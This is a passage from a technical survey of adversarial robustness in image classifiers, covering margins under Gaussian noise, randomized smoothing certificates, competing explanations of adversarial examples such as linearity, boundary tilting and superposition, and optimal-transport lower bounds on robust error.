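This equivalence between the margin and PR does not extend to the KL bound, which depends on the average loss and therefore on the scale of the logits. In the earlier horse-and-frog example, with a margin of 0.2 and $\sigma = 0.05$, doubling every logit reduces the average loss on noisy copies from 0.0024 to about 0.0002 without changing any label or moving the boundary.

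The choice of distance also matters. Gaussian noise tests the $L_2$ margin, while the standard CIFAR-10 attack has an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. If all the weights in $w$ have the same size, this attack can cross any boundary within an $L_2$ distance of 1.74. Noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ would cross a boundary at that distance in fewer than one in $10^{67}$ noisy copies. Even a linear classifier can therefore have a PR indistinguishable from 100% and zero accuracy under attack, much like the noise-trained networks in PRBench. PAT has a higher PR than PGD training but lower accuracy under attack, which is compatible with a flat boundary for the same reason.

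### Random directions on curved boundaries

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) compared the margin with the distance to the boundary along a random direction. If the boundary is flat, a step in a random direction makes only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ as much progress as a step straight towards it, so the distance along a random direction is roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times the margin. On CIFAR-10 this factor is about 55, so a photograph with a margin of 0.5 would have to move about 28 in a typical random direction to reach the boundary, which is half the diagonal of the pixel cube.

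They also studied an attacker who can choose any change within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions. The distance then falls to about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the margin, or ten times the margin when $m$ is 1% of $d$. In one demonstration, they restricted the changes to faint combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various sizes and positions, and a network labelled the altered image a pineapple.

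Their theorem for curved boundaries applies to any given image, but it requires the boundary between two classes to be extremely flat. At every point of the boundary, a large ball must fit on each side, touching the boundary only at that point. For a single random direction on CIFAR-10 and a margin of 0.5, the published condition requires a ball radius of at least 7,680, while the diagonal of the pixel cube is 55. For a subspace with 1% of the dimensions, the required radius is at least 250.

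Real networks follow the formula much better than this strict condition suggests. Fawzi and colleagues tested four networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using subspaces with between a hundredth and a quarter of the dimensions. The average distance was never more than 10% above the prediction. This is good evidence that boundaries are nearly flat close to ordinary images. It is weaker evidence about fully random noise, because even the smallest subspace tested had several dimensions in which the attacker could choose the best direction.

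### Predicting the margin from errors in noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the flat-boundary formula to check whether adversarial examples are closer than the error rate in noise would suggest. If a linear classifier gets 1% of noisy copies of an image wrong at $\sigma = 0.1$, its decision boundary must be 0.23 from the clean image. On CIFAR-10, that distance is about 1/24 of the length of a typical noise vector, so even a modest error rate in noise implies a nearby adversarial example.

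For each test image, they found the noise scale at which a network's error rate was 1%, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction, in both ordinary and noise-trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The prediction was least accurate for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, whose nearest errors were further away than its errors in noise implied.

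Individual images can differ a lot from the prediction. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, noise at $\sigma = 0.08$ produced the label "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of copies. The formula puts that boundary at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack reached the label at 0.189. But an untargeted attack found the label "indri" (a kind of lemur) at only 0.024. If the boundary were flat, 38% of noisy copies would be labeled "indri" at that distance, so unless the noise did produce that many, the boundary must curve.

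The flat-boundary approximation also fails under heavy noise. With a single flat boundary, at most half the noisy copies of a correctly labelled image can fall on the wrong side, but the ordinarily trained ResNet-18 in the PAT experiments misclassified about 84% of them at noise scale 0.2.

Ford and colleagues recommend noise as a quick check on new defences. Several published defences that only hid their gradients from attackers did no better than an undefended network in Gaussian noise. But a defence can fail this check and still work. Adversarial training made one MNIST network more resistant to small attacks but no better at classifying noisy digits.

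### What holds for every boundary

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality makes no assumption about the shape of the boundary. Suppose Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ around a photograph lands in the classifier's error region with probability $\mu < 1/2$. We can enlarge this region by adding every point within a distance $t$ of it. Among all regions with the same starting probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gains probability most slowly. A half-space reaches a probability of one half at $t = -\sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, so any other error region reaches one half at that distance or a smaller one. Therefore, at least half of all noisy copies lie within that distance of an error.

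At $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, at least half the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error. This is a statement about noisy copies, which lie about 5.5 from the photograph. It does not limit how close the photograph itself is to an error. Three possible error regions on CIFAR-10 have the same error rate but very different margins:

| Error region | Error rate in noise | Median distance from a noisy copy to an error | Margin of the photograph |
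|---|---|---|---|
| Everything beyond a flat boundary | 1% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Everything more than 5.7 from the photograph | 1% | 0.16 | 5.7 |
| The flat case plus a tiny ball of errors nearby | 1% | 0.23 | 0.01 |

The tiny ball adds almost nothing to the overlap but cuts the margin from 0.23 to 0.01, so PR doesn't determine a photograph's margin.

Ford and colleagues estimated the distances from noisy copies to the decision boundary by running 200 steps of PGD on 1,000 copies of each image. All five networks came close to the isoperimetric limit. Ford and colleagues infer that adversarial training makes noisy images more robust mainly by reducing errors in noise. This is reasonable for noisy images, but the theorem doesn't extend it to clean ones.

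*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) groups this result with other arguments that use the same inequality to derive adversarial examples from ordinary test errors. The other arguments need the images of each class to follow a suitably concentrated distribution, whereas Gaussian noise has the required form by construction. One of them, *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), studies artificial data on spheres, where the only way to make adversarial examples rarer is to make fewer errors. It notes that real images may behave differently, since adversarial training had improved robustness without reducing ordinary test error.

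### Stable under noise, open to attack

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, turned the question around and asked how well random noise can reveal a nearby boundary. They drew noise uniformly from a ball of radius $\delta$ around an input with a margin of $r$. If the boundary is flat, the probability of crossing it is at most

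$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{r^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{d/2}.$$

On CIFAR-10, with noise up to ten times as long as the margin, this probability is about one in ten million. It falls exponentially with the number of dimensions only if the total length of the noise stays fixed. Sutton and colleagues stress the exponential fall and suggest that the result doesn't depend on the choice of noise. But the length of Gaussian noise with a fixed $\sigma$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, and its error rate is $\Phi(-r/\sigma)$ in any number of dimensions.

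Their fuller model draws the data at random as well. Each class fills a ball of radius 1, the centres of the two balls are close together, and a flat boundary runs halfway between them. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any plane through its centre. The two balls therefore share almost none of their volume, and nearly every input is close to the boundary but on the correct side. With 3,072 dimensions, centres 0.2 apart and uniform data, their bounds give the following:

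- The classifier gets at most one input in ten million wrong.
- All but one input in ten million have a margin of at most 0.2.
- Random changes of length up to 0.2 produce an error for at most about 2 inputs in 100,000.

A classifier can therefore be accurate and stable under noise, yet still open to attack. Sutton and colleagues extend the model to boundaries that slope gently relative to a plane, but the limits weaken as the slope increases.

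They attribute the paradox to the small gap between typical inputs and the boundary. In another model, the two classes fill half-balls that touch along their flat faces, so there is no gap. Random changes equal in length to the radius then change the labels of about a quarter of all inputs, in any number of dimensions.

Sutton and colleagues also tested networks that each separated two CIFAR-10 classes. In the median case, an attack succeeded on about 90% of test images. They then applied 2,000 random changes to each of these images and counted the images on which at least one change caused an error:

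| Maximum length of random changes, relative to the attack | Images with at least one error |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.17% |
| 5 times | 2.57% |
| 10 times | 40.57% |

Random noise is much weaker than an attack, but it causes more errors than a flat boundary would allow. With a flat boundary, their formula gives errors on at most 0.02% of images when the noise is ten times as long as the attack. Part of the difference may come from the attack, which searched for the shortest successful change along a single direction and so probably overestimated many margins. If every estimate were 60% too high, a flat boundary would give errors on about 40% of images at ten times the attack's length. It would still give almost no errors at five times, so some images must have much smaller margins than the attack found, or boundaries that curve towards them.

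These theorems cover different inputs:

| Result | Inputs covered | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate $\Phi(-r/\sigma)$ | Any given image | Flat |
| Random-direction distance of about $\sqrt{d}$ times the margin | Any given image, for most random directions | Flat or very nearly flat |
| Gaussian isoperimetric inequality | At least half the noisy copies of an image | Any shape |
| Exponential limit on errors from noise in a ball | Any given image | Flat |
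| Accurate, stable under noise and open to attack | Most inputs drawn at random from the two balls | Flat, with an extension to gentle slopes |

*On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Tyukin, Higham and Gorban, 2020) proves a related theorem that allows more complicated boundaries. This theorem also covers only inputs drawn at random from a class that lies inside a ball, and it requires points with other labels to lie close to every point on the ball's surface.

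### Turning noise into a guarantee

Randomised smoothing avoids the problem of the tiny ball by replacing the classifier with one that returns whichever label the original gives most often to noisy copies of the input. A small pocket of errors next to the photograph has almost no effect on which label is most common.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far the input can move before the vote can change. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the original classifier labels a noisy copy "horse", and suppose it is above one half. The smoothed classifier then returns "horse" everywhere within an $L_2$ distance of

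$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

For the proof, imagine that an attacker moves the photograph by $\delta$, which moves the centre of the noise with it. The error region has probability $1 - p_A$ before the move. Of all the regions with that probability, the one that gains most from the move is a half-space directly ahead, with its boundary at right angles to $\delta$. Even in this worst case, "horse" keeps a probability of

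$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\lVert \delta \rVert_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which is above one half as long as $\lVert \delta \rVert_2 < R$. The worst case is a linear classifier, for which $R$ equals the true margin. The guarantee covers any given image and any original classifier, but it applies only to the smoothed one. The original may still be wrong a tiny distance away.

For example, suppose $\sigma = 0.25$ and a network labels 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies "horse". A standard statistical bound then gives $p_A \geq 0.989$ with 99.9% confidence. The guaranteed radius is $0.25 \times 2.29$, or 0.57. No change shorter than that can alter the smoothed label. The noise itself is much longer, typically about 14 on CIFAR-10.

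Sutton and colleagues argue that certifying robustness with random noise takes exponentially many samples, because sampling so rarely finds an error. This would be a serious problem for certifying the original classifier. Smoothing derives its guarantee from a low error rate, so it doesn't need to find errors, but the number of samples still limits the radius it can certify. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the right label, we can't rule out an error rate of 0.007%, so the radius can't exceed about $3.8\sigma$. Guaranteeing $5\sigma$ would take at least 24 million copies, all labelled correctly.

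Larger radii therefore need more noise, which makes the images harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues trained the original classifier with noise of the same strength. Noise training offers little protection by itself, but here it was part of a provable defence. On ImageNet they guaranteed a correct label for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Each guarantee took 110 seconds to compute, while an ordinary prediction with 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds.

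Newer versions pass each noisy copy through a diffusion model that removes the noise before classification. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, report that this guarantees 64.4% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5 and 52.4% at 1.0, with $\sigma = 0.5$. They also let the noise level vary between images. A smoothed network first chooses a level, then a smoothed classifier uses it to choose the label. The guarantee holds within the smaller of two radii, one for the choice of noise level and one for the label. On CIFAR-10 they certified these percentages of test images, using 10,000 noisy copies:

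| $L_2$ radius | $\sigma = 0.25$ | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 1.0$ | Noise chosen for each image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.61% | 73.49% | 47.98% | 70.53% |
| 0.5 | 57.02% | 49.46% | 32.17% | 45.27% |
| 0.75 | 35.30% | 38.20% | 25.16% | 34.15% |
| 1.25 | 0% | 19.54% | 14.49% | 17.84% |
| 1.75 | 0% | 0% | 7.32% | 8.83% |

The zeros come from the sampling limit, which is about $3.2\sigma$ with 10,000 copies. When the noise is chosen for each image, one classifier works at every radius in the table and beats an earlier method of the same kind at most of them. But a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5 does better at every listed radius up to 1.25, even though Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier only for the variable version. The variable version also takes 60% longer, 22.6 seconds per image instead of 14.1.

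*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reduces the computation needed for randomized smoothing by passing the noise through a locally linear approximation of the network. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing at nearly ten times the speed.

Guarantees are still far weaker than measured robustness. An $L_2$ radius of 1.74 would cover every $L_\infty$ change of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and the best certified accuracy in the table at about that radius is 8.83%. The best adversarially trained networks keep roughly 75% accuracy under AutoAttack. The comparison is somewhat unfair to smoothing, because an $L_2$ ball of that size also contains many changes that exceed the $L_\infty$ limit. AutoAttack can also miss errors, so its accuracy figure may be too high, whereas smoothing proves that no error exists within the radius (apart from the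 0.1% chance of an unlucky sample).

### Which images should get more weight in training

If small margins cause adversarial examples, training should concentrate on the images with the smallest margins. Several methods do this. MMA enlarges the margins of correctly classified images up to a chosen limit. GAIRAT gives more weight to images that PGD can push over the boundary in fewer steps, and MAIL bases the weights on the gap between the predicted probabilities of the true label and the most probable wrong label.

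PAT seems to do the opposite, because its weights favour samples with low loss. With exact weights, though, PAT reduces to noise training, which concentrates on images near the boundary. For a flat boundary, the error rate is $\Phi(-r/\sigma)$, and as training moves the boundary slightly further away, it falls at a rate proportional to $e^{-r^2/(2\sigma^2)}$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, that rate is 163,000 times as large for an image with a margin of 0.1 as for one with a margin of 0.5. Maximising PR therefore weights images by their margin.

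Maximising PR differs from a margin method in how much weight it gives to images farther from the decision boundary. An attacker with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5 can fool the classifier on images with margins of 0.1 and 0.4. With training noise of $\sigma = 0.1$, maximising PR gives the second image less than a thousandth of the weight of the first. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the second image gets 30% of the weight of the first, so stronger training noise brings the weighting closer to that of a margin method.

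The tolerance in Robey and colleagues' method has a similar geometric meaning. On a flat boundary with Gaussian noise, allowing errors on 1% of noisy copies is the same as requiring a margin of at least $2.33\sigma$. On a curved boundary, the same tolerance allows a thin spike of misclassified inputs to reach almost to the photograph. The exact objective even lets the classifier mislabel the photograph itself, as long as it gets 99% of the noisy copies right.

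Extra weight on difficult images can also make a network look more robust than it is. GAIRAT lost much of its apparent advantage when attackers multiplied its logits by a constant before running PGD. The PAT experiments show a similar pattern for MART, which gives extra weight to misclassified images. Zhang and colleagues attacked each network both with standard PGD and with the Carlini–Wagner loss. Accuracy under attack was as follows:

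| Dataset and network | Standard PGD: PGD training | Standard PGD: MART | Carlini–Wagner: PGD training | Carlini–Wagner: MART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 45.80% | 51.30% | 44.94% | 47.02% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-50-2 | 46.54% | 46.83% | 44.33% | 42.29% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 22.48% | 26.88% | 21.18% | 23.51% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | 24.04% | 24.67% | 22.00% | 21.15% |

MART leads in all four cases under standard PGD. With the Carlini–Wagner loss, its lead shrinks by about half or more on ResNet-18, and it falls behind on WRN-50-2. PAT is well behind PGD training under both, scoring 30.51% on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with the Carlini–Wagner loss.

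## Why misclassified inputs lie so close to ordinary ones

On the overlap account, adversarial examples are images near the original photograph on which the classifier's loss is high. The account doesn't explain why the loss is high there, because $p_{\text{vic}}$ is only that loss in another form. A small margin doesn't explain it either, since it just means that a decision boundary is close. We can read several other proposed explanations as claims about the shape of $p_{\text{vic}}$ around the photograph.

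### Small changes that add up

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the best-known explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Networks behave in a largely linear way, because linear parts are easier to train, and a linear function of many inputs can change a lot when each input changes a little. Take a linear score $w \cdot x$ on a CIFAR-10 image, and suppose that all 3,072 weights have a size of 0.1. An attacker who shifts each brightness value by $\epsilon = 8/255$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by

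$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = 0.031 \times 307 \approx 9.6.$$

Shifts of the same size with random signs typically change it by only 0.17.

This reasoning led to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single-step attack. A maxout network, whose units each return the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Real networks are not exactly linear, even over such short distances. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) finds that, in networks made of many linear pieces, a path in the FGSM direction crosses more pieces than a path in a random direction. The paper treats this as a refutation of the linear explanation. But the number of pieces doesn't show how much the slope changes between them, and if the changes are slight, the output can stay nearly linear along the path. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026),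 in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point out that multi-step attacks work better than FGSM, which is better evidence that the nonlinearity matters.

A more basic problem is that evidence for the correct label also adds up over the pixels. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2020) compared three networks with the same number of inputs. A ResNet-50 trained on 11 classes of random static, each with its own narrow band of brightness values, withstood FGSM better than a network trained on 11 ImageNet categories, which did better than one trained to recognise 11 photo-editing styles. High dimension and linear parts are therefore not enough to make a classifier fragile.

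Li and colleagues also tried to test linearity directly, by training MNIST networks with different penalties on large weights. Smaller weights lowered the networks' confidence in wrong answers but had no consistent effect on accuracy under attack. This is a weak test, because smaller weights can shrink the logits without moving the decision boundaries.

### Boundaries that tilt towards the data

Linearity explains how small changes can add up, but a flat boundary could still lie far from the data. Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin proposed in 2016 that boundaries lie close to the data because they tilt along directions in which real images hardly vary.

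In a simple example, each image consists of only two numbers. The first is near −1 for horses and near +1 for frogs, while the second is close to 0 for both, with a standard deviation of 0.01. A classifier that uses only the first number has a margin of 1 on a typical horse. If the classifier also adds ten times the second number to its score, it still labels nearly every real image correctly, because the extra term is usually about 0.1. But the margin falls to 0.1. The smallest change that causes an error now shifts the first number by 0.01 and the second by 0.1, about ten times its standard deviation. Using the second number this way causes almost no errors on real images, so ordinary training creates little pressure to correct it.

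Adi Shamir and colleagues' 2021 dimpled manifold model is similar, except that the boundary runs along the set of natural images and bends in shallow dimples to put each image on the correct side.

Both pictures imply that attacks should leave the data manifold, the thin set of images that the real data could produce. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested this in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* with FONTS, an artificial dataset of shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated letters. Because they knew exactly how each image was generated, they could search for the closest valid letter to each adversarial example. The closest letter was almost always the original image, so the attack had left the manifold nearly at right angles.

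They found the same on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold around each image with its 50 nearest neighbours. But each image has 784 pixels, and a random change would keep about 97% of its length after we remove the part that lies in a given 50-dimensional subspace. We would therefore expect almost any change unrelated to the data to be nearly at right angles to the manifold. The result shows that attacks don't favour realistic changes, but it gives little specific support to tilting.

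Errors on the manifold are the main difficulty for both explanations. Stutz and colleagues trained a generator for each class, then attacked the generator's internal description of an image instead of the pixels. This produced realistic changes, such as an 8 without its tail, that still fooled the classifier. Such examples were much harder to find. They conclude that these are ordinary generalisation errors, which become rarer with more training data, but that the amount of data has little effect on robustness to regular attacks.

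The overlap account covers errors both off and on the data manifold. A Gaussian $p_{\text{dis}}$ puts nearly all its samples off the manifold, while a learned $p_{\text{dis}}$ is meant to keep them on it. In both cases the overlap consists of nearby images with high loss, but more data would mainly help with errors on the manifold.

There is also some evidence that hard-to-classify training images distort the boundary. Li and colleagues removed the CIFAR-10 images that ten shallow networks all consistently misclassified, then trained a deeper network on the rest. This network was more accurate under attack than one trained on all the images or one trained with the same number of random images removed. They suspect that networks build narrow "bridges" to connect unusual images to the rest of their class, but acknowledge that the test is indirect.

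### Patterns that predict the label

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that a classifier can be responding to real evidence when it responds to an adversarial change, whereas the explanations so far treat that response as a mistake. For example, a faint texture might be more common in photos of frogs than in other photos. Using the texture makes a network more accurate, but people don't notice it, and an attacker can add it to a photo of something else with a tiny change.

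To test this, they altered images until an existing network gave them a chosen wrong label, then trained a new network on the altered images with those wrong labels. To a person, the training set would look mislabelled, with horses labelled "frog". The new network still learned to classify ordinary photographs, which is strong evidence that the alterations contained patterns that help identify the classes. Such patterns would also explain why robust networks tend to be less accurate on unaltered images.

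Adversarial examples can occur even when the data contains no fragile patterns. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) built a task in which each input number is evidence for exactly one class, and attacks still succeeded. They argue that fragility depends on how a network stores a pattern, so the same pattern could be robust in one network and fragile in another.

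### Class regions that spread in every direction

Salvatore and colleagues blame the regions that a network assigns to each class. They define the region for "frog" as every image to which the network gives a frog probability above 0.9. To sample from it, they start with random static, follow the gradient that raises this probability, and stop once it passes 0.9. They then count the directions in which the samples vary, using the participation ratio

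$$d_{\text{PR}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th main direction. Equal variance in three directions and none in the others would give 3.

The ratio is about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and about 10 for photographs of one class. For CLIP, which matches images to captions, the regions have more than 135,000 dimensions out of 150,528, even when the caption is random letters.

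They argue that a region with so many dimensions must be close to every image. The squared difference between two random points in the pixel cube averages 1/6 in each direction. If a region extends far enough in some directions, only the other directions contribute to the distance. In a simplified model with a region of $d$ dimensions, the expected squared distance is therefore about $(3072 - d)/6$, plus a term for the region's limited extent. It falls from about 500 for a region of few dimensions to about 50 for one with all 3,072. But even 50 corresponds to a distance of about 7, four times the $L_2$ length of the largest change within the usual 8/255 limit, so the model does not bring class regions close enough to explain adversarial examples.

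The evidence from real networks is better. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, greater robustness was associated with lower dimension and a longer distance from static to the region. Distances from real photographs also increased with robustness but were slightly shorter. The participation ratio averaged about 250 in the most robust networks.

Some of this correlation comes from how the samples were made, however. If a region is very close to the starting static, the search stops almost immediately and the sample still looks like static, which varies in all 3,072 directions. The measured dimension therefore partly reflects how short the search was. The threshold of 0.9 is also harder to reach for robust networks. They give correctly classified photographs a probability of only 60% to 70%, compared with 95% or more for many ordinary networks, so the search has to go further. Separating these effects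 would require matching the thresholds, or lowering the dimension directly and seeing whether robustness improves.

The participation ratio does not measure the total volume of $p_{\text{vic}}$, which is how Zhang and colleagues describe the normalising constant $Z_{\text{vic}}$. Halving a cube's width leaves the ratio at 3,072 but divides the volume by $2^{3072}$. For the targeted $p_{\text{vic}}$ at $c_2 = 1$, $Z_{\text{vic}}$ for "frog" is the average frog probability over the whole cube, which anyone can estimate by running the network on random static.

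Suppose a network confidently labels nearly all static "frog", but a slight change can turn any piece of static into any other class. $Z_{\text{vic}}$ would be near 1 for "frog" and near 0 for the other nine labels, yet all ten regions would have participation ratios near 3,072. For the untargeted form in PAT, the relationship reverses, because lowering the frog probability across the cube raises $Z_{\text{vic}}$ for photographs of frogs. An attack depends on whether a region is near the photograph, and a region can be near almost every image while having very little volume.

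Li and colleagues tested a related suspicion, that networks are fragile because their probabilities must add up to 1, with no option for "none of these". They gave an MNIST network a separate yes-or-no probability for each digit. This lowered its confidence under attack, but improved its accuracy only against weak attacks and reduced it against strong ones.

### More features than dimensions

In superposition, a network layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be at right angles to one another. Activating one feature therefore partly activates or suppresses others. This usually does little harm because few features are active at once, but an attacker can choose combinations of features that real images never produce.

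Suppose a layer has two dimensions for four classes. "Horse" points right, "frog" left, "deer" up and "dog" down. An image has evidence of 1.0 for horse, 0.8 for deer and none for the others, so the network classifies it as a horse. An attacker then adds 0.3 of frog evidence. Because "frog" points the opposite way from "horse", the horse score drops to 0.7 and the network classifies the image as a deer, although the evidence for horse is still the strongest. If each class had its own dimension, the same change would not affect the choice between horse and deer.

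*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that small artificial networks became more than three times as vulnerable as superposition formed, in close step with the number of features per dimension. The paper is hesitant about how much this explains in practice. Stevinson and colleagues went further with a linear network that first compresses its input with a matrix $W_e$, then computes a score for each class from the result. If $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions for the current and target classes, the best small change is

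$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j).$$

PGD found changes very close to this direction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be exact agreement). But the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores, so PGD should find this direction in any linear network, with or without superposition. Tests on networks with as many dimensions as classes, which stored the classes at right angles to one another, were more informative. In 1,000 attempts, no attack changed the network's answer without also changing the correct answer.

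Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. An attack that turned a truck into a car also suppressed "horse" and raised "ship", as expected from the directions of those classes. The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Ordinary networks usually have hundreds of dimensions in that layer, and attackers still fool them on almost every image. Superposition of the class directions therefore can't be the main cause in those networks, although features in earlier layers might still interfere. Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

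*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that the interference compounds, because unwanted activity in one layer becomes input to the next. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (Dapello, Feather and colleagues, 2021) reports a pattern consistent with this. In an ordinary ResNet-50, sets of attacked copies of the same image grew wider from layer to layer, while in an adversarially trained one their width stayed stable. However, the sets also widened in networks with random internal noise, even though these were more robust than the ordinary network. In these noisy networks, the representations of clean and attacked images overlapped, which made the attack harder to distinguish from the network's own noise.

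### Three facts that an explanation should cover

The table compares the explanations on three well-known facts about adversarial examples. "Predicts" means the fact follows from the explanation, and "permits" means the explanation is compatible with both the fact and its opposite.

| Explanation | Attacks transfer between models | One change fools a model on many images | Adversarial training makes loss gradients look meaningful |
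|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity | Predicts, if models learn similar weights | Predicts | Permits |
| Boundary tilting | Permits | Predicts, if the tilt is similar everywhere | Predicts |
| Fragile features | Predicts | Permits | Predicts |
| High-dimensional class regions | Permits | Permits | Predicts in part |
| Superposition | Predicts, if models arrange features alike | Predicts in linear networks | Predicts in part |
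| Overlap of $p_{\text{dis}}$ and $p_{\text{vic}}$ | Permits | Permits | Permits |

In the most direct test of why attacks transfer between networks, Stevinson and colleagues trained networks that stored seven classes in two dimensions, and varied how often evidence for different classes occurred together. When the classes were independent, each network arranged them differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. Linking the classes in pairs raised this to 33%. A pattern that linked all seven made every network arrange them in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred. The experiment establishes a cause of transfer in an artificial task, but shared fragile features could produce the same effect in real networks.

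In the ImageNet attacks of Zhang and colleagues, examples made at $c = 20$ fooled an ordinary EfficientNet-B7 66.0% of the time and an adversarially trained one 44.2% of the time. These results are consistent with either explanation, because adversarial training could make a network ignore some fragile patterns or could rearrange the network's features.

On the overlap account, an example drawn for one network fools another only if the second network's $p_{\text{vic}}$ is also high there, and the definitions don't connect the two. Networks trained on the same photographs could plausibly learn similar loss surfaces, but the reason for the similarity would have to come from one of the other explanations. Supporters of the overlap account could at least measure the similarity by drawing samples from one network's $p_{\text{adv}}$ and averaging the probability that another network gives to the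 target label.

Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed in 2017 that a single small change, called a universal perturbation, can fool a network on a large share of images. This is easy to understand for a linear classifier, because the best direction for turning "horse" into "frog" is the same for every horse. The formula for superposition in a linear network doesn't depend on the image either. High-dimensional class regions explain why every photograph might have errors nearby, but not why those errors should lie in the same direction for different photographs.

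Supporters of the overlap account could extend it to a distribution over changes $\delta$ that must work on $n$ images at once:

$$p(\delta) \propto e^{-c_1 \lVert \delta \rVert_2^2} \prod_{i=1}^{n} e^{c_2 f(x_i + \delta,\, y_i)}.$$

Where the loss is roughly linear, this distribution is a Gaussian centred on $\frac{c_2}{2c_1}$ times the sum of the $n$ loss gradients. If the gradients point in similar directions, their sum grows in proportion to $n$ and one change can raise the loss on all the images, but if the directions are unrelated, the sum grows only like $\sqrt{n}$ and has little effect on the loss for any one image. The extension would let attackers sample universal perturbations, but whether effective ones exist depends on how the gradients line up, which the account does not determine.

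**Meaningful gradients.** The loss gradients of an ordinary network look like noise, while those of an adversarially trained network often follow recognisable shapes. The fragile-features explanation predicts this, because a network that can no longer rely on hidden patterns has to use more visible ones. The boundary-tilting explanation predicts it too. In the two-number example, removing the tilt turns the gradient away from the number that hardly varies and towards the one that separates horses from frogs. The superposition explanation makes a looser prediction, noted in *Toy Models of Superposition*, that robust networks might be easier to interpret.

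The evidence for high-dimensional regions is mixed. In one network with 71.07% robust accuracy, Salvatore and colleagues sampled recognisable images of horses, dogs and deer from the lowest-dimensional regions. Samples from most other regions still looked like noise. Even in the most robust networks, the main directions of variation matched those of real photographs only slightly better than chance.

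The neighbourhoods of real photographs fill only a tiny part of the cube, and the overlap account does not restrict the slope of the frog density elsewhere. This weakens an argument its supporters could make, that any remaining slope should lead from horses to frogs because adversarial training lowers the frog density around every horse photograph but keeps it high around frogs.

The probabilistic account predicts that meaningful gradients will affect how adversarial examples look. The gradient of $\ln p_{\text{vic}}$ is a multiple of the loss gradient, so if following the loss gradient makes an image look recognisably like a frog, samples from $p_{\text{adv}}$ should start to look like frogs too. Zhang and colleagues saw this effect when they attacked an adversarially trained MNIST network with a Gaussian $p_{\text{dis}}$. When the original digit was a 1, most of the altered images looked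 like the target digit.

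## Overlap between the classes themselves

The overlap of $p_{\text{dis}}$ and $p_{\text{vic}}$ depends on the classifier, so training can change it. But the images of two classes can also overlap. If some images of horses look almost the same as some images of frogs, every classifier will make mistakes under attack. The lowest possible error depends only on the data and the attacker's budget.

### The lowest possible error

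Suppose a horse photograph and a frog photograph are at most $2\epsilon$ apart, and an attacker can move any image by up to $\epsilon$. The attacker can then move both photographs to their midpoint. The classifier returns a single label there, so it gets at least one of the photographs wrong.

If we can form three such pairs from ten horses and ten frogs without using any image twice, every classifier gets at least 3 of the 20 images wrong, or 15%. We can't use an image twice because one error can account for several pairs. If three horses are all close to the same frog and to no other, a classifier can label the whole area "horse" and get only the frog wrong.

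For continuous distributions, we pair up probability instead of single images. Let $p_H$ and $p_F$ be the distributions of horses and frogs, both equally common, and let $M$ be the largest share of the two that we can pair within a distance of $2\epsilon$. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, and Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, proved that the lowest possible error under attack is exactly

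$$R^*_\epsilon = \frac{M}{2}.$$

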